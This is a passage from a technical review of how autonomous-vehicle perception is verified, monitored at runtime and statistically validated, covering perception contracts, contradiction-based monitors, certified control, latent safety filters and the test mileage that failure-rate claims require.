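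The method summarises each condition as a matrix, and multiplying the matrices gives the result for a sequence of conditions. If the sequence is unknown, a simpler rule gives an upper limit. Suppose the probability of an error is at most $\varepsilon$ in every condition, whenever the system starts within certain limits, and that it is again within those limits at the end if no error has occurred. Over $k$ periods, the probability of an error is then at most

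$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 1%, this is 9.6% after ten periods and 63% after a hundred. The order of the conditions no longer matters, but someone still has to list them in advance, and a condition such as a wet taxiway at dusk would need its own data.

### Does the model still fit?

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) address what happens when the system moves to a new environment. They first measure how often perception makes each error in the original environment, and express each probability as a range. They then use software to calculate the lowest probability of success that these ranges allow. Finally, they collect data in the new environment and estimate the probability that its error rates are still within the ranges. The result gives both a minimum probability of success and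 a level of confidence in that minimum, such as "we are 70% confident that the system succeeds at least 58% of the time".

Those numbers are typical of their first experiment, in which a simulated agent had to reach a target whose position it could measure only roughly. The model guaranteed a success rate of at least 58%. In four tests in the original environment, the agent succeeded every time, and the confidence that the model still fitted was between 65% and 78%. The researchers then added a constant error to the measurements. In ten such environments, the success rate ranged from 2.5% to 50.5%, and the confidence was always zero.

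The method clearly detected these large changes. The researchers left out smaller ones because they could not be sure whether the model should still apply, so the experiment does not show how well the method would detect a gradual decline. They also used the median confidence over all states so that states with little data would not dominate the result. A model could therefore fit poorly in almost half the states, including the most dangerous ones, and still get a good score.

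The guarantee depends on how detailed the model is as well as on the system. In a separate comparison, the guaranteed success rate rose from 3.6% to 99.98% when the researchers divided the space into squares with sides of 0.5 units instead of 1. A safe system can therefore get a low guarantee because the model is too coarse.

*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models perception errors directly. Random noise affects each measurement, and a Markov chain determines when perception misses an object and when it recovers, so a miss can last for some time. The paper derives conditions under which the average squared tracking error of a cruise-control system stays bounded. This is weaker than a safety guarantee. For example, if the average squared error in the gap is at most 1 m², the error could still be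 3 m or more up to 11% of the time.

### Where the gap goes

The main objection to all these methods is that they only move the gap between the requirement and the perceived state. A contract replaces the requirement that the car be safe with a requirement that perception conform to the contract, but whether it conforms still depends on the true state. Perception has to conform in every state and environment the contract covers, and engineers can test only a sample. They also have to decide which environmental factors to include. Miao and colleagues leave this to domain experts, who may miss some.

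A perception contract makes explicit an assumption that the safety guarantee already relied on. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) examined 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance and found 423 assumptions behind their guarantees. Only 8.5% of the labels they gave these assumptions concerned sensing or perception. They conclude that many safety guarantees depend on good perception without saying so, and they urge researchers to state such conditions and test them. A guarantee that relies on perfect perception without stating it is as dependent on perception as one with a contract, but the contract gives testers a condition to measure.

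An explicit contract also helps engineers find faults. Miao and colleagues traced all 12 of their failures to one broken condition. When developers retrain the detector, they have to test conformance again, but the proof about the controller remains valid. Hoss and colleagues see a similar advantage when the planner changes, since without an agreed interface even a minor update could require recalculating the safety measures for perception. The differences between the three steering controllers suggest some caution here, because a new planner may take the car into states that the earlier tests hardly covered.

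Testing conformance requires the true state, which a simulator provides automatically. On a real road, engineers need separate measurements or human labels, which can be wrong. Even if all 5,000 independent samples in a test conformed, the true violation rate could be as high as about 0.06%, at 95% confidence. At ten readings a second, that would allow one violation roughly every three minutes. Successive readings from a few hours of driving are not independent, so the real uncertainty would be larger.

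## What can be checked while the car is driving?

A *runtime monitor* is a component that checks a specification while the car is driving. Unlike a conformance test, it cannot compare perception with the true state, but it can still catch many faults if they show up in its data.

### Satisfied, violated or unknown

A monitor should report whether the system's actual behaviour meets the requirement, but it receives only readings, and several different behaviours may have produced the same ones. *Requirements-based Monitors for Real-Time Systems* (Peters and Parnas, 2002) uses the four-variable model to describe two kinds of monitor. A *pessimistic* monitor accepts a reading only if every behaviour that could have produced it meets the requirement, so it sometimes raises false alarms. An *optimistic* monitor accepts a reading if at least one of those behaviours meets the requirement. Peters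 and Parnas consider this kind unsuitable for safety-critical systems because it sometimes misses violations.

In one example, a robot arm traces a path through a maze and must keep its pen a set distance from the walls. A tablet under the maze measures the pen's position to within 2 mm. A pessimistic monitor adds 2 mm to the required distance, and an optimistic one subtracts 2 mm. If the required distance is less than 2 mm, the optimistic monitor accepts a pen that is touching a wall, even when the tablet reports its position correctly. If the corridors are too narrow, the pessimistic monitor rejects every position, because even a pen in the middle might be too close to a wall.

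Running both monitors gives three possible verdicts: satisfied if the pessimistic monitor accepts, violated if even the optimistic one rejects, and unknown otherwise. In the car-following example, with a minimum gap of 40.4 m and an error of up to 3 m in the perceived gap, a reading above 43.4 m means satisfied, one below 37.4 m means violated, and anything in between means unknown. In these three drives, the readings are a minute apart:

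| Perceived gaps | Possible true gap at the decisive reading | Was the gap long enough at every reading? |
|---|---|---|
| 48 m, 46 m, 45 m | 42 to 48 m | Satisfied |
| 48 m, 42 m, 46 m | 39 to 45 m | Unknown |
| 48 m, 42 m, 36 m | 33 to 39 m | Violated |

In the second drive, the good final reading does not show whether the gap was too short one minute earlier. In the third, no later reading can undo the violation, so someone has to restart the monitor once the car is back in a known state.

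A verdict can also be unknown because the drive isn't over. A monitor can find "the gap is always long enough" false during the drive, but cannot confirm it until the car has parked. It can confirm "the car eventually gives way" once that happens, but cannot rule it out before the drive ends, because the car might still give way later. Peters and Parnas recommend replacing such rules with deadlines.

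Knowledge of physics can turn an unknown verdict into a definite one. If both cars travel at exactly the same speed, the gap between them cannot change. A reading of 45 m followed by one of 42 m therefore means the true gap is between 42 m and 45 m, which satisfies the rule. The second reading alone would not have been enough to show this.

Sampling also makes timing uncertain. Suppose the car must start braking within 0.5 s of a danger appearing, and the monitor takes a sample every 0.3 s. If one sample shows the danger and the next shows the braking, the delay could have been anything up to 0.6 s, so a pessimistic monitor has to reject even a prompt response. Peters and Parnas require the timing error to be less than half the permitted delay, which here means sampling more often than every 0.25 s.

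### Whose sensors does the monitor use?

A *software monitor* reads the same inputs and outputs as the software it checks, while a *system monitor* has its own sensors. A software monitor can only check whether the software responds acceptably to the inputs it receives. It would catch a planner that keeps driving when the perceived gap is 36 m. But if perception misses the lead car, the monitor and the planner both receive data showing an empty lane, so the monitor accepts the decision to drive on.

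A separate radar might detect the missing car, but it makes errors of its own. With or without the radar, the verdicts are correct only if the sensors behave as the designers described, for instance in a perception contract.

### Looking for contradictions

Perception faults often cause contradictions, which a monitor can find without knowing the true state of the road. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes a monitor built for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. It compares the objects reported by the camera, lidar and radar detectors, and by the module that merges their results. For each pair of these sources, it checks whether both report the same number of objects in the area they both cover, whether the positions agree to within 2.5 m, and whether the labels match.

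The monitor can also compare successive outputs from the perception system. An object should not vanish while it is in view, and its movement should be physically possible. If the system places a car 60 m ahead in one frame and 45 m ahead a tenth of a second later, the gap would have to close at 150 m/s, so at least one position must be wrong.

A contradiction does not show which output is at fault, so Antonante and colleagues combine the results of 18 tests in a probabilistic model. The model has learned how often each test misses a fault or raises a false alarm, and it uses these rates to find the most likely set of faults.

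The number of simultaneous faults the monitor can identify depends on how the designer assumes tests respond to faults. In a version of the analysis without probabilities, the monitor can always identify up to five faults if every test fails exactly when something it covers is wrong. If a test may pass when everything it covers is wrong, for instance because two detectors miss the same object, the number falls to three. If a test may either pass or fail whenever anything is wrong, the monitor is not guaranteed to identify even a single fault.

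Tests of the monitor covered ten kinds of simulated scene, including an overturned lorry and two turkeys crossing the road. Averaged over 16 possible faults, its answers were right 93.3% of the time. Most of those faults are absent at any given moment, so this average overstates how well the monitor detects faults. It identified about 67% of the faults that were present, and about 85% of the faults it reported were real. A basic alarm that sounded whenever any test failed was better at detecting whether anything was wrong, with 89.1% accuracy against 76.7% for the probabilistic model, which sometimes classified a real contradiction as a false alarm.

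### Temporal logic for perception

Engineers can write such checks as formulas. Ordinary temporal logic has no convenient way to refer to the same object in different video frames, or to the detector's confidence in it. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) adds both. In slightly simplified notation, a rule against flickering detections is

$$\Box\,x.\,\forall i\,\Big[\big(C(x,i)=\text{ped} \wedge P(x,i)>0.7\big) \rightarrow \Box\,y.\,\big(x \le y \le x+5 \rightarrow C(y,i)=\text{ped} \wedge P(y,i)>0.5\big)\Big]$$

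Here $C(x,i)$ is the class of object $i$ in frame $x$, and $P(x,i)$ is the confidence. The formula requires that, in every frame, if perception labels an object as a pedestrian with confidence above 0.7, then for the next five frames it must still label that object as a pedestrian with confidence above 0.5.

Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL) adds relations between regions of the image, so a rule can require an object's box to overlap with its box in the previous frame. The tool PerceMon checks such formulas while perception is running. The verdict on a new pedestrian stays unknown for up to five frames, or half a second at ten frames a second. The rule also needs an exception for people who walk out of view.

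If perception never detects the pedestrian at all, the "if" part of the formula is never true, and perception satisfies the rule perfectly.

### When the sensors agree and are wrong

In one simulation by Antonante and colleagues, a deer crosses the road. The radar detects it but the camera does not, and the monitor raises an alarm 7.2 s before the collision. The car could have stopped in 1.4 s. As the car gets closer, the deer leaves the radar's field of view, and neither the camera nor the lidar detects it. For a few metres, the remaining sensors all show an empty road, and the alarm stops until the deer comes back into the radar's view.

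Antonante and colleagues suggest that a better test could take into account that the deer is unlikely to have vanished. That would help here because the radar had detected the deer earlier. It would not help with an object that every sensor had missed from the start, and Cao and colleagues' comparison shows that camera and lidar detectors often miss the same objects.

### Would the plan still be safe?

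Contradictions are common, and a car that braked for each one would hardly get anywhere. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a way to decide which ones matter. When a monitor finds a fault, the car constructs a plausible alternative scene. If the radar has detected something that the camera missed, for example, the alternative scene contains an object at that position. The car then predicts how traffic might develop in both scenes and compares the risk to its current plan:

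$$\text{relative risk} = P(B > \theta \mid A \le \theta)$$

$A$ is the danger in the perceived scene, $B$ is the danger in the alternative scene, and $\theta$ is a threshold that $A$ rarely exceeds. Suppose 99% of the predicted futures in the perceived scene stay below $\theta$, but only 5% in the alternative scene do. The relative risk is then at least 1 − 0.05/0.99, or about 95%, however $A$ and $B$ are related. The car raises an alarm if this lower limit is above a chosen level, such as 90%. If the missed object is a car parked across the street, the two sets of predictions hardly differ and there is no alarm.

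The researchers injected faults into 100 simulated scenarios, 24 of which ended in a collision. With its best settings, the method gave a warning in 22 of the 24, on average 4.7 s before impact, and raised 5 false alarms in the other 76. A worst-case method, which assumed that other road users might steer towards the car, warned of 23 of the collisions but also raised an alarm in 71 of the 76 harmless scenarios.

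These results cover only the last step. The researchers built the alternative scenes by adding small random errors to the simulator's true state, whereas a real car would have to infer them from conflicting sensors. If every sensor missed the pedestrian, the alternative scenes would omit the pedestrian too. The method has a statistical guarantee, but at the best-performing setting its formula would require about 15,000 predictions per scene, and the experiment used 1,000.

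### Making the driving system supply evidence

The checks so far let the car proceed unless something looks wrong. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) instead requires evidence that the proposed action is safe. (This is Daniel Jackson of MIT, not the Jackson who wrote about lifts.) The main driving system must send a small monitor a *certificate* containing the action and the sensor data that shows it is safe. The monitor blocks the action if the evidence is inadequate, so an empty object list is no longer enough to let the car drive on.

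Certified Control argues that a monitor should be simple enough to verify, should intervene only when necessary, and should prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions. A monitor that interprets the sensor data itself can hardly meet all three requirements. In snow, for example, it needs complicated software to tell snowflakes from obstacles. The paper's design leaves that interpretation to the main system and has the monitor check the evidence the main system sends, because checking evidence is much easier than finding it. The sensors sign their data cryptographically, so the main system can choose which readings to send but cannot forge any.

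The lidar certificate is a set of points covering the lane ahead. Each point is direct evidence that nothing blocked the laser beam up to that distance. The monitor checks that every point is at least a stopping distance away, that the points extend to the edges of the lane, and that the gaps between them are small enough. If the main system leaves out the points that fell on an obstacle, this leaves a gap and the monitor rejects the certificate.

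The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow. The main system removed the reflections from the confetti, and the monitor accepted the remaining points. When the researchers altered the main system to also remove thin cables, which stood for fallen branches, the monitor did not let the car proceed. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the main system and its libraries, and the researchers proved by hand that the monitor's code met its specification. The test version did not yet include signatures for the lidar points.

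The proof guarantees only that the lane contains no obstacle that is both wider than the horizontal spacing and taller than the vertical spacing. If the horizontal spacing were 30 cm and the vertical spacing 50 cm, the certificate would rule out a child but not a 10 cm pole or a plank lying across the road. A paper bag and a rock of the same size leave the same hole, so the monitor stops the car for both. The certificate also covers only the lane, so it does not rule out a person about to step into the lane.

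Lane markings are harder to certify because they are a convention, not a physical obstacle. The certificate for lane markings contains a camera image and the proposed lane lines. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel, the right distance apart, and match the visible markings. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the monitor caught several errors that openpilot corrected a few seconds later. It also rejected some good lane lines because queuing cars hid the markings or the paint had faded. Each check took about 0.18 s, which is too slow for a real car.

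A strip of sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like a lane line and might pass both checks. The researchers therefore added lidar points to show that each line lay on the ground. The monitor then rejected a strip of tape raised on a platform to look like a lane line. However, it accepted the main system's estimate of where the ground was without evidence, so an error in that estimate could defeat the check.

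### Choosing where to look

A monitor with limited bandwidth may be able to reduce its uncertainty by choosing which sensor to read next. Udupa and Fu (2026), in *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring*, measure that uncertainty as the entropy of whether the system will fail within the next $k$ steps. The entropy peaks at 1 bit when the probability of failure is 50%, and falls to about 0.08 bits when the probability is 1% or 99%. They trained a neural network to pick the readings that keep the entropy low, with a penalty for using the sensors too much.

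In their simulation, a robot carries a chemical through a building with 45 locations while two other agents wander around. The monitor can read one of ten proximity sensors at a time, and each reading has a 15% chance of missing what is there. The table shows the Brier score, which measures the error in the predicted probability of failure (lower is better):

| Steps ahead | Random sensor choice | Learned choice | Perfect knowledge of the current state |
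|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.056 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.193 | 0.094 | 0.058 |
| 15 | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.112 |

Better choices removed about 70% of the error that came from not knowing the current state, while using slightly fewer sensing resources. But random choice is a weak baseline, and the monitor had an exact model of how everything moved. With a wrong model, the entropy could be low even though the monitor's estimate was wrong.

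### What to do when the verdict is unknown

Treating "unknown" as "violated" is the cautious choice, but it doesn't determine what the car should do. In the car-following example, a car that perceives a gap of 42 m can simply slow to 1 m/s below the lead car's speed. The gap then grows by a metre every second, and the verdict should change to "satisfied" within a few seconds.

Braking hard can cause a crash. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a lorry 20 m behind it at the same speed. The lorry takes 1 s to respond and then brakes at 5 m/s². If the car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 m. The lorry needs 60 m to stop and has only 45 m, so it hits the car. If the car brakes at 3 m/s², the gap shrinks by less than 4 m. Gentle braking is therefore a better response to a doubtful detection, unless an obstacle is so close that only hard braking would avoid it. Stopping can also leave the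 car on a level crossing, in the middle of a junction or in the path of a fire engine.

Jackson and colleagues consider emergency braking on an empty motorway clearly unacceptable, but acknowledge that their own monitor could cause it if a bug in the main system produced a bad certificate for a safe action. Handing control to a person is not reliable either, because people become less alert when they only supervise.

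A fallback also has to begin while it can still work. In the *Simplex* architecture, a simple, carefully verified controller takes over from a complex one before the system leaves the set of states from which the simple controller can recover. The Boeing 777 similarly has a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747. But in the standard Simplex design, both controllers use the same perception, so if it misses a pedestrian, the backup can't respond to that pedestrian either. The planner by Orzechowski and colleagues always keeps a safe ending that it has already checked, so it doesn't have to search for one at the last minute.

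### Driving models without an object list

Some driving systems use a single neural network that turns sensor data directly into steering and acceleration. Such an *end-to-end* model may never produce an explicit distance to the car ahead, which the RSS formula requires, so a safety rule needs some other input.

Developers can train the network to output estimates of objects and distances as well as driving commands. The monitor can then apply the following-distance rule to these *auxiliary outputs*. This catches commands that conflict with the network's own estimates. But the estimates and commands come from largely the same calculations, so if a pedestrian is missing from the estimates, the command may well not account for that pedestrian either. The estimates can also contain errors that don't affect the driving but would cause the monitor to intervene needlessly.

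A separate perception system gives the monitor its own object list, but it requires more hardware and has all the perception problems described so far. The same system could also select the lidar points for a certificate. Jackson and colleagues warn that end-to-end models are a poor fit for their approach because it assumes that designers can explain why the main system's actions are safe. With such a model, a certificate could still show that the lane was clear, but not that the model produced its command for a good reason.

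### Latent safety filters

The monitor can also work with a learned internal state. A *world model* is a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how an action will change it. A *latent safety filter* uses these predictions to block dangerous actions. It gives each latent state $z$ a safety value, which, leaving out a discount factor, is

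$$V(z) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z'_a)\big\}$$

where $\ell(z)$ is negative if a classifier recognises $z$ as a failure, and $z'_a$ is the predicted state after action $a$. A negative value means that the system has already failed or that, according to the model, no action can prevent failure. If the planned action leads to a state with a value close to zero or below, the filter replaces it with the safest available one.

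The world model can be badly wrong about situations missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car that had never driven into one of two forbidden areas during training. The model predicted that the car would jump out of that area to a safe place. The paper's filter therefore compares the predictions of several networks, and also treats a state as a failure if they disagree by more than a threshold set by conformal prediction.

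They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pull out the middle block of a stack without toppling the top one, from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Avoids known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Also avoids unfamiliar states | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The last filter halved the failure rate, but it overrode the robot's planned action 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the filter that avoided only known failures. On a real robot playing Jenga, it also reduced failures when the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. Seo and colleagues do not claim it can prevent every failure. They note that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations, and assume that nothing unexpected disturbs the system or the camera image.

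All these tests involved hazards that the camera could see. A parked van looks the same whether or not a child is standing behind it, so both situations can produce the same latent state. Comparing several networks would not help, because a parked van is familiar and the networks would probably all predict a clear road. Seo and colleagues trained the filter on labels for visible failures. The filter also minimises expected violations instead of guarding against the worst case, so even if the training data included children running out from behind vans, it might allow the risk because most vans have nobody behind them. The car would still need an explicit assumption about hidden pedestrians to limit its speed.

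## How can the gap be measured without knowing the true state?

Developers don't have the true state either, so to measure how often perception is wrong, they compare its output with a *reference*, a better estimate of the same scene. Hoss and colleagues distinguish a reference from the ground truth, which would describe the world perfectly. A reference only has to be more accurate than the system under test, but its errors still affect the result.

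Suppose a detector finds 950 of the 1,000 pedestrians in a set of recordings, so it misses 5%. The people labelling the recordings overlook 20 pedestrians in dark clothing, and the detector misses the same 20. The measured miss rate is then 30 out of 980, or 3.1%. If the detector had found one of those 20, the test would have counted that correct detection as a false one.

### Where reference data comes from

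| Reference | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels on the car's own recordings | Needs no extra equipment | People can hardly label what the sensors did not capture |
| Better sensors on the test car | Checks the car's own sensors independently | The same objects are hidden, and an autonomous car may already carry the best sensors available |
| Satellite positioning on other road users | Accurate to a few centimetres | Covers only equipped road users, and buildings, trees and tunnels disturb the signal |
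| Camera on a drone | Sees behind most obstructions | Treetops and bridges block the view |
| Majority vote among the car's sensors | Could work for a whole fleet | Wrong whenever most of the sensors make the same mistake |
| Simulator | Exact | Describes a simulated road, seen by simulated sensors |

A reference can also disturb the test. A pedestrian can carry the positioning equipment in a backpack, but the backpack changes how the pedestrian looks to the car's sensors. External references also add timing errors. If the gap to the car ahead is closing at 20 m/s and the reference's clock differs from the car's by 0.05 s, a perfect measurement appears wrong by a metre.

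Hoss and colleagues point out that rare reference errors may not matter in a small experiment but become likely over the distances that safety assurance requires. Suppose a perception system fails dangerously once in 10 million hours, and the reference system falsely reports such a failure once in 100,000 hours. There will be about 100 false reports for every real failure, and someone has to check each report by hand.

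### The perception triangle

Czarnecki and Salay describe perception as a triangle that connects a concept, the real situations it applies to, and the sensor data. For example, they define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither in a vehicle nor riding one. This definition leads from the concept to real people, while perception goes from a real person through the sensor data to the concept.

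During development, human labellers usually interpret the recorded data, and the software learns to reproduce their labels. A test on labelled recordings therefore compares two interpretations of the same data, and neither the labeller nor the software can go back to the street to check what was there.

Measurement engineers deal with unknowable true values by listing everything that could make a result wrong and estimating the effect of each. They can correct a systematic error once they have found it, but they remain uncertain about whether the correction is right. Czarnecki and Salay want developers to do the same for perception, and they name seven sources of uncertainty, which fall into four groups:

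| Question | Sources of uncertainty | Ways to assess them |
|---|---|---|
| Do people agree on the right answer? | Unclear concepts; labelling mistakes | Compare the answers of several labellers |
| Does enough information reach the software? | Distance, darkness and obstructions in the scene; properties of the sensors | Vary these factors in tests |
| What has the model learned? | Situations missing from the development data; the trained model's behaviour | Count how often each situation occurs in the data; measure the model's confidence |
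| Does the road match the data? | Differences between development and operation | Detect unfamiliar inputs while driving |

A high score on a test set covers only part of this list. For instance, it does not show what happens when a camera in a customer's car is slightly out of alignment.

### Estimating reliability from disagreement

A reference is expensive, so Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019), in *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, asked whether developers could do without one. Their method compares the outputs of several sensors that cover the same area to estimate how often each is wrong. The data could come from ordinary cars with human drivers.

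The method treats the true state as an unknown that is either "object" or "no object" at each moment. Let $q$ be the probability that an object is there, $d_i$ the probability that sensor $i$ detects it, and $f_i$ the probability that sensor $i$ reports an object when there is none. If the sensors' errors are independent, the probability of a particular pattern of reports $y_1, \dots, y_n$ (1 for "object", 0 for "nothing") is

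$$q\prod_{i=1}^{n} d_i^{\,y_i}(1-d_i)^{1-y_i} \;+\; (1-q)\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,y_i}(1-f_i)^{1-y_i}$$

The first term covers moments when an object is present, and the second covers moments when there is none. Developers count how often each pattern occurs and calculate the values of $q$, $d_i$ and $f_i$ that best explain the counts. Three sensors can produce eight patterns, whose frequencies must add up to 1, so the data supply seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns, so the same data cannot also test whether the errors are independent. Five sensors supply 31 independent numbers for 11 unknowns, so the model can also include some dependence between errors.

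The assumption about dependence can change the answer a great deal. In this simplified example, a camera and a lidar never report ghosts:

| | Errors are independent | Errors share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both detect the object | 810 | 810 |
| Only the camera detects it | 90 | 90 |
| Only the lidar detects it | 90 | 90 |
| Neither detects it | 10 | 60 |
| Detection rate of each sensor | 90% | 86% |
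| Share of objects that both miss | 1% | 5.7% |

Developers can see only the first three rows, which are identical in both cases. An object that every sensor misses does not appear in the data, so the estimate of how many such objects there are comes entirely from the model. The comparison of camera and lidar detectors on nuScenes showed that real detectors miss the same objects more often than they would if their misses were independent.

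With synthetic data, Berk and colleagues recovered the correct reliabilities when the statistical model described the dependence adequately. They say the main challenge is checking the model without a reference. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) tried the method on real data from five sensors, and its estimates were of the same order of magnitude as those from labelled data. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) also got close estimates using Waymo's public dataset, but the results were sensitive to the method's settings. The method may therefore help to find a sensor that performs much worse than expected, but it cannot yet support a precise claim about rare failures.

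### How many hours without a failure?

Even a perfect reference would not solve the problem of rarity. If failures occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of seeing none in $N$ hours is $e^{-\lambda N}$. This falls to 5% when $\lambda N$ is about 3. A test of $N$ hours without a failure therefore supports, at 95% confidence, the claim that

$$\lambda \le \frac{3}{N}$$

By the statistical *rule of three*, it takes 30 million hours of driving without a failure to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ an hour. One car driving nonstop would need about 3,400 years, and 10,000 cars driving ten hours a day each would need 300 days.

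A car that only just meets the target will almost certainly fail this test:

| True failure rate per hour | Chance of 30 million hours without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ (just meets the target) | 5% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 22% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 74% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 97% |

Developers could allow one failure, but the test would then take about 47 million hours. They must decide this before the test starts, because extending it only after a failure gives an unsafe car another chance to pass by luck.

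The number of hours required also depends on the confidence level. ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, uses the same formula in an example about automatic emergency braking. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard uses a confidence level of 67%. At that level, 11 million hours would be enough to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, while 99% confidence would take 46 million.

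A system that passes a test at 95% confidence can have much less than a 95% chance of meeting the target. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a case in which only 20% of the systems that developers test are good enough. If good systems pass half the time and bad ones 5% of the time, then out of every 100 systems tested, 10 good ones and 4 bad ones pass, so almost 30% of those that pass miss the target.

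A Bayesian calculation gives the probability that the system meets the target, but it needs an assumption about which failure rates were plausible before the test. For a target of 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018), in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, calculate that about two billion hours without a failure are enough, compared with three billion under the rule of three. Their test is shorter because their starting assumption gives more weight to very low failure rates than a neutral one would. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify a shorter test.

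All these figures assume a constant failure rate and independent failures, and Berk and colleagues argue that neither assumption holds for sensors. A low sun can cause errors in many measurements in a row, and bad weather can raise the error rate for hours. If heavy rain made up 1% of a test of 30 million hours, the car would have driven in it for 300,000 hours. With no failures, those hours would support a claim of at most 10⁻⁵ failures an hour in heavy rain, which is a hundred times the limit supported by the whole test.

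### Reducing the test distance

Betschinske and colleagues assess ten ways to shorten such tests. Each has gaps or other substantial weaknesses, and none can fully replace driving on real roads.

One way is to separate a dangerous action from the harm it causes. Suppose false emergency braking must cause no more than one rear-end collision in ten million hours. If one false braking in ten leads to a collision, the car may brake falsely once in a million hours, and the test need be only a tenth as long. But that fraction depends on how closely other drivers follow, and it may change with the car's behaviour.

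Developers can also measure an earlier, more frequent event. For example, a car might brake falsely only after wrongly predicting a collision. If at most one false prediction in 1,000 leads to braking, developers can show that false braking occurs less than once in a million hours by showing that false predictions occur less than once in 1,000 hours. That takes 3,000 hours without a false prediction, compared with three million hours for a direct test of false braking. However, establishing the limit of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 false predictions, none of which may lead to braking. At one per 1,000 hours, collecting them would take three million hours.

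The saving therefore depends on already having the false predictions, for instance from running the new software on recordings from older vehicles. Developers would then have to show that these false predictions resemble those the new car would make on the road. The uncertainty in both estimates also carries over to the overall result, so if each estimate has 95% confidence, the result has at least 90%.

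Developers could also drive more often in difficult conditions and correct the result afterwards. If a test contained ten times as much fog as normal driving, each failure in fog would count as a tenth of a failure. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had applied this correction to road tests. The correction would require describing how routes, traffic and weather are distributed in normal driving, which involves a very large number of factors.

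### Rain, darkness and partly hidden signs

Tests can also look for conditions in which perception fails, without estimating how often it fails overall. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes such a test, in which a car in the CARLA simulator approached a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h). Five object detectors examined the camera images, and their average confidence had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 m from the sign, the distance it needed to stop comfortably.

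The first set of tests varied cloud, rain, fog and two angles of the sun at three levels each, along with four degrees of obstruction, for a total of 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. The second set had 1,056 scenarios with harsher weather, more kinds of obstruction and altered signs. Fog and a low sun (including darkness) had the greatest effect among the weather factors.

Good weather did not guarantee detection. With a clear sky and a parked ambulance covering part of the sign, average confidence was close to zero at the stopping distance and reached 0.75 only at distances below 13.55 m. With heavy rain, fog and a tree in front of the sign, confidence rose above the threshold at 19.55 m, fell well below it again, and became reliably high only at about 8 m.

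The researchers also drove a real car towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person. At 25 mph, all five detectors missed the sign when the car reached its stopping distance of 19 m. Their agreement was therefore no evidence that they were right, and using a majority vote as a reference has the same weakness.

The study reports selected cases and no overall failure rate. One would not mean much, because the grid gave every level of fog and rain equal weight, though some levels are more common than others in real weather. The detectors had also been trained on a general collection of photographs, with no extra training for driving.

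### Testing by risk

*Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) proposes choosing test images by risk. Engineers define *risk slices*, groups of images that share a dangerous condition, such as night or small and distant pedestrians. Each slice has a weight, and an image's score is the sum of the weights of its slices. Developers examine the highest-scoring images first and state which slices have too few images to support a conclusion.

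Hüger tried this on 1,000 images from the Zenseact Open Dataset, a public collection of driving recordings, using six slices. A language model suggested the original list of slices, which Hüger then reviewed and shortened. From the 1,000 images, each method selected 200:

| Selection method | Images that count as critical failures | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.0% | 95.5% |
| Simple rules | 35.0% | 94.7% |
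| Highest risk score | 98.5% | 87.3% |

An image counts as a critical failure if it belongs to at least one slice and the detector misses at least one pedestrian in it. Of the 1,000 images, 634 belonged to no slice, so at most about 37% of randomly selected images would be expected to be critical failures. Much of the difference in the first column therefore follows from the definition. In fact, the detector missed a smaller share of pedestrians in the high-risk images.

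The pool contained only two night images and three with glare. The risk method selected both night images but none with glare, and no selection method could make up for the missing data. A more serious limitation is that three of the slices (small pedestrians, crowds and pedestrians near vehicles) relied on what a detector had found. If the detector missed everyone in an image, none of these slices would include that image. Hüger acknowledges that the labels for the slices may share the detector's weaknesses.

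The requirement to report coverage is useful even without the scoring. A result for night driving that rests on two images should say so.

### What simulation can show

A simulator provides the exact position of every object, which removes labelling errors. It can also repeat the same scene with one change, which makes it well suited to showing that fog delays detection or that a planner responds badly to a missed object. Developers can test dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk.

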